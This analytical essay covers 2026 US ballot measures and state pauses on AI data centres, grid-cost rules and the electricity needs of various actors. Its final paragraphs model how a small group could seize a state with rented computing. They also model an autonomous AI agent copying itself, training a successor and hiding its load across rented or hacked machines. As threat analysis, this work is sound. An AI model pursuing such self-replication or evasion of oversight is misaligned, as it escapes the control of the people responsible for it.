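On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's higher count of 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Only Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents, voted in favour of data centres. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall chose restrictions.

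Money seems to have helped the industry very little. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in reporting a high figure, but the opponents won nearly everywhere. People can judge a proposed site by their own electricity bills and water supply, so they probably give less attention to advertisements about it than to advertisements about an unfamiliar candidate.

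Many of the measures cap new sites at 25 MW, which excludes any large AI data centre. The one at New Carlisle already has more than 40 times that capacity. But the United States has about 19,500 municipalities, and a developer needs approval from only one that has enough land and electric power. If a town refuses, the project usually moves elsewhere and may be delayed by some months.

The measures also often don't apply to approved projects, because state law may protect permits developers already hold. National Law Review reports early signs that approved sites with power are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. Local opposition may therefore give AI companies that built early an advantage over rivals that did not.

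A refusal by a whole state is harder to avoid. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped large new data centres for up to a year while officials write rules for them. This was the first statewide pause (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). It applies to sites that can draw at least 50 MW, and the state had 30 applications pending. According to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026), at least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium by late October.

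New York's pause is less strict than a bill the legislature had passed, and Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, preferred the pause. Other states have chosen reviews. CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy* reports that Maryland now assesses every project of 25 MW or more that seeks state help or permits. Baltimore County extended its own moratorium through 2027 the day before the governor signed the executive order.

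### The Texas pause

Texas's pause on new data centres matters more than New York's because Texas had been one of the easiest places in America to build them. On 3 August 2026 the governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to approve no more data-centre connections until they had audited every project in the queue. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), the audit covers each site's owners, finances, power, water and effect on its neighbours. ERCOT postponed its first batch study, so even projects that had already posted financial security had to wait.

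The pause did not cover the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, or sites that generate all their own power and so need no connection. In September Abbott partly closed the second gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data-centre projects. After environmental groups found that the agency was still clearing some projects, it suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

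Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. The environmental agency resumed its normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published anything. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott's office had told the agency ERCOT had finished gathering information. The first data-centre permit after that apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

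The pause on grid connections was still tied to the audit in early December. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Of more than 400 projects, 95% had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six had agreed to publish their answers. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and wants approvals to stop until legislators pass new laws, so developers could face a second pause soon after the first.

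The pause has delayed new projects by about four months so far. Four idle months would cost $2.6 billion at a 1 GW site with its chips already installed, but most projects in the queue are far from that stage. Developers that had already secured power kept building. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site grew from six buildings to eight during the autumn.

### Who pays for the grid

Many people oppose data centres because they expect to pay for them through their electricity bills. According to TechRadar, the IEA has found no consistent link between data centres and higher electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new site can lower other customers' bills because it shares the cost of existing lines. Prices are more likely to rise where the utility has to build new equipment and spreads the cost over all its customers.

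Suppose a $44 billion, 1 GW site needs $500 million of new lines and substations. If the utility charged this to five million households, each would pay $100. If the developer paid, the site would cost about 1% more. A rule that makes data centres pay for these upgrades should therefore hardly deter an AI company, while removing one of the main reasons for refusing its site.

States are moving towards such rules. A 2025 Texas law makes large users cover most of the grid upgrades they need, prove control of their site, disclose duplicate applications and accept losing power in an emergency. In 2026 Governor Abbott told regulators to make data centres pay in full (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Developers can also expect contracts with minimum bills for many years, so that other customers do not pay for a power line to a site that closes early. Virginia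 also plans standards for dividing these costs (Krishnan, *Maryland Joins Virginia in Tightening Data Center Rules With New Accountability Framework*, 2026).

Financially weaker companies will find the rules harder to meet. A start-up that must promise 15 years of payments before it has any customers may not find a lender, whereas Amazon or Google can easily sign the same contract. The rules may also clear speculative applications out of the queue, which would help the remaining applicants.

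### Why smaller actors need little power

Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours for a typical reply, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. (Its older estimate, in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, was about half that.) A campaign that held 100 million conversations of five replies each would therefore use

$$500 \text{ million} \times 0.6 \text{ Wh} = 300 \text{ MWh}.$$

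A 1 GW site draws that much electricity in 18 minutes, or in nine minutes on the older estimate. The electricity would cost about $25,000 at the price in Epoch AI's cost model.

The conclusion would hardly change even if the estimate were badly wrong. If each reply used a thousand times as much energy, as some AI agent tasks do, the conversations would need 300,000 MWh. A 1 GW site could supply this in 12.5 days, for about $25 million. Spread over a year, they would use less than 4% of the site's capacity.

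A power shortage could raise a campaign's costs if companies with too few data centres charged more for their models. But computing made up very little of the cost per persuaded voter in Chen and colleagues' study, so even a doubled price would hardly matter. It would hardly matter to a covert operation either, and if one supplier ran short, the operation could switch to another or run a smaller model on its own computers.

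A mass chatbot service needs relatively little power if people use it only for text. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received 50 simple replies a week, the service would draw about 214 MW on average, roughly a quarter of the capacity at Abilene. AI companies need many gigawatts because they also train new models, run experiments and sell more demanding services, such as video and agents that work for hours. A power shortage would limit that work before it limited text chat.

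A small group that wants control of a state could likewise rent the computing power it needs, unless its plan depended on having better AI than anyone else. In that case, it would need a frontier developer's data centres or the developer's cooperation. A group already in government would have an advantage, because officials can move a favoured site up the queue for a grid connection or delay a rival's connection.

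An AI agent acting for itself would use very little power at first. If a server draws 10 kilowatts all year, it uses about $7,300 of electricity, a small part of the $175,000 it might cost to rent. The agent would have far more trouble paying the rent and keeping the owner's consent than finding electricity. Power would become a serious limit only if the agent made a very large number of copies of itself or tried to train a more capable successor. Running 100,000 such servers would take a gigawatt, about as much as the largest AI site in operation. If the agent gathered them in one place, it would have to apply to a utility for power like any other developer. It could avoid this by spreading across thousands of rented or hacked machines, but their owners might notice the extra load.
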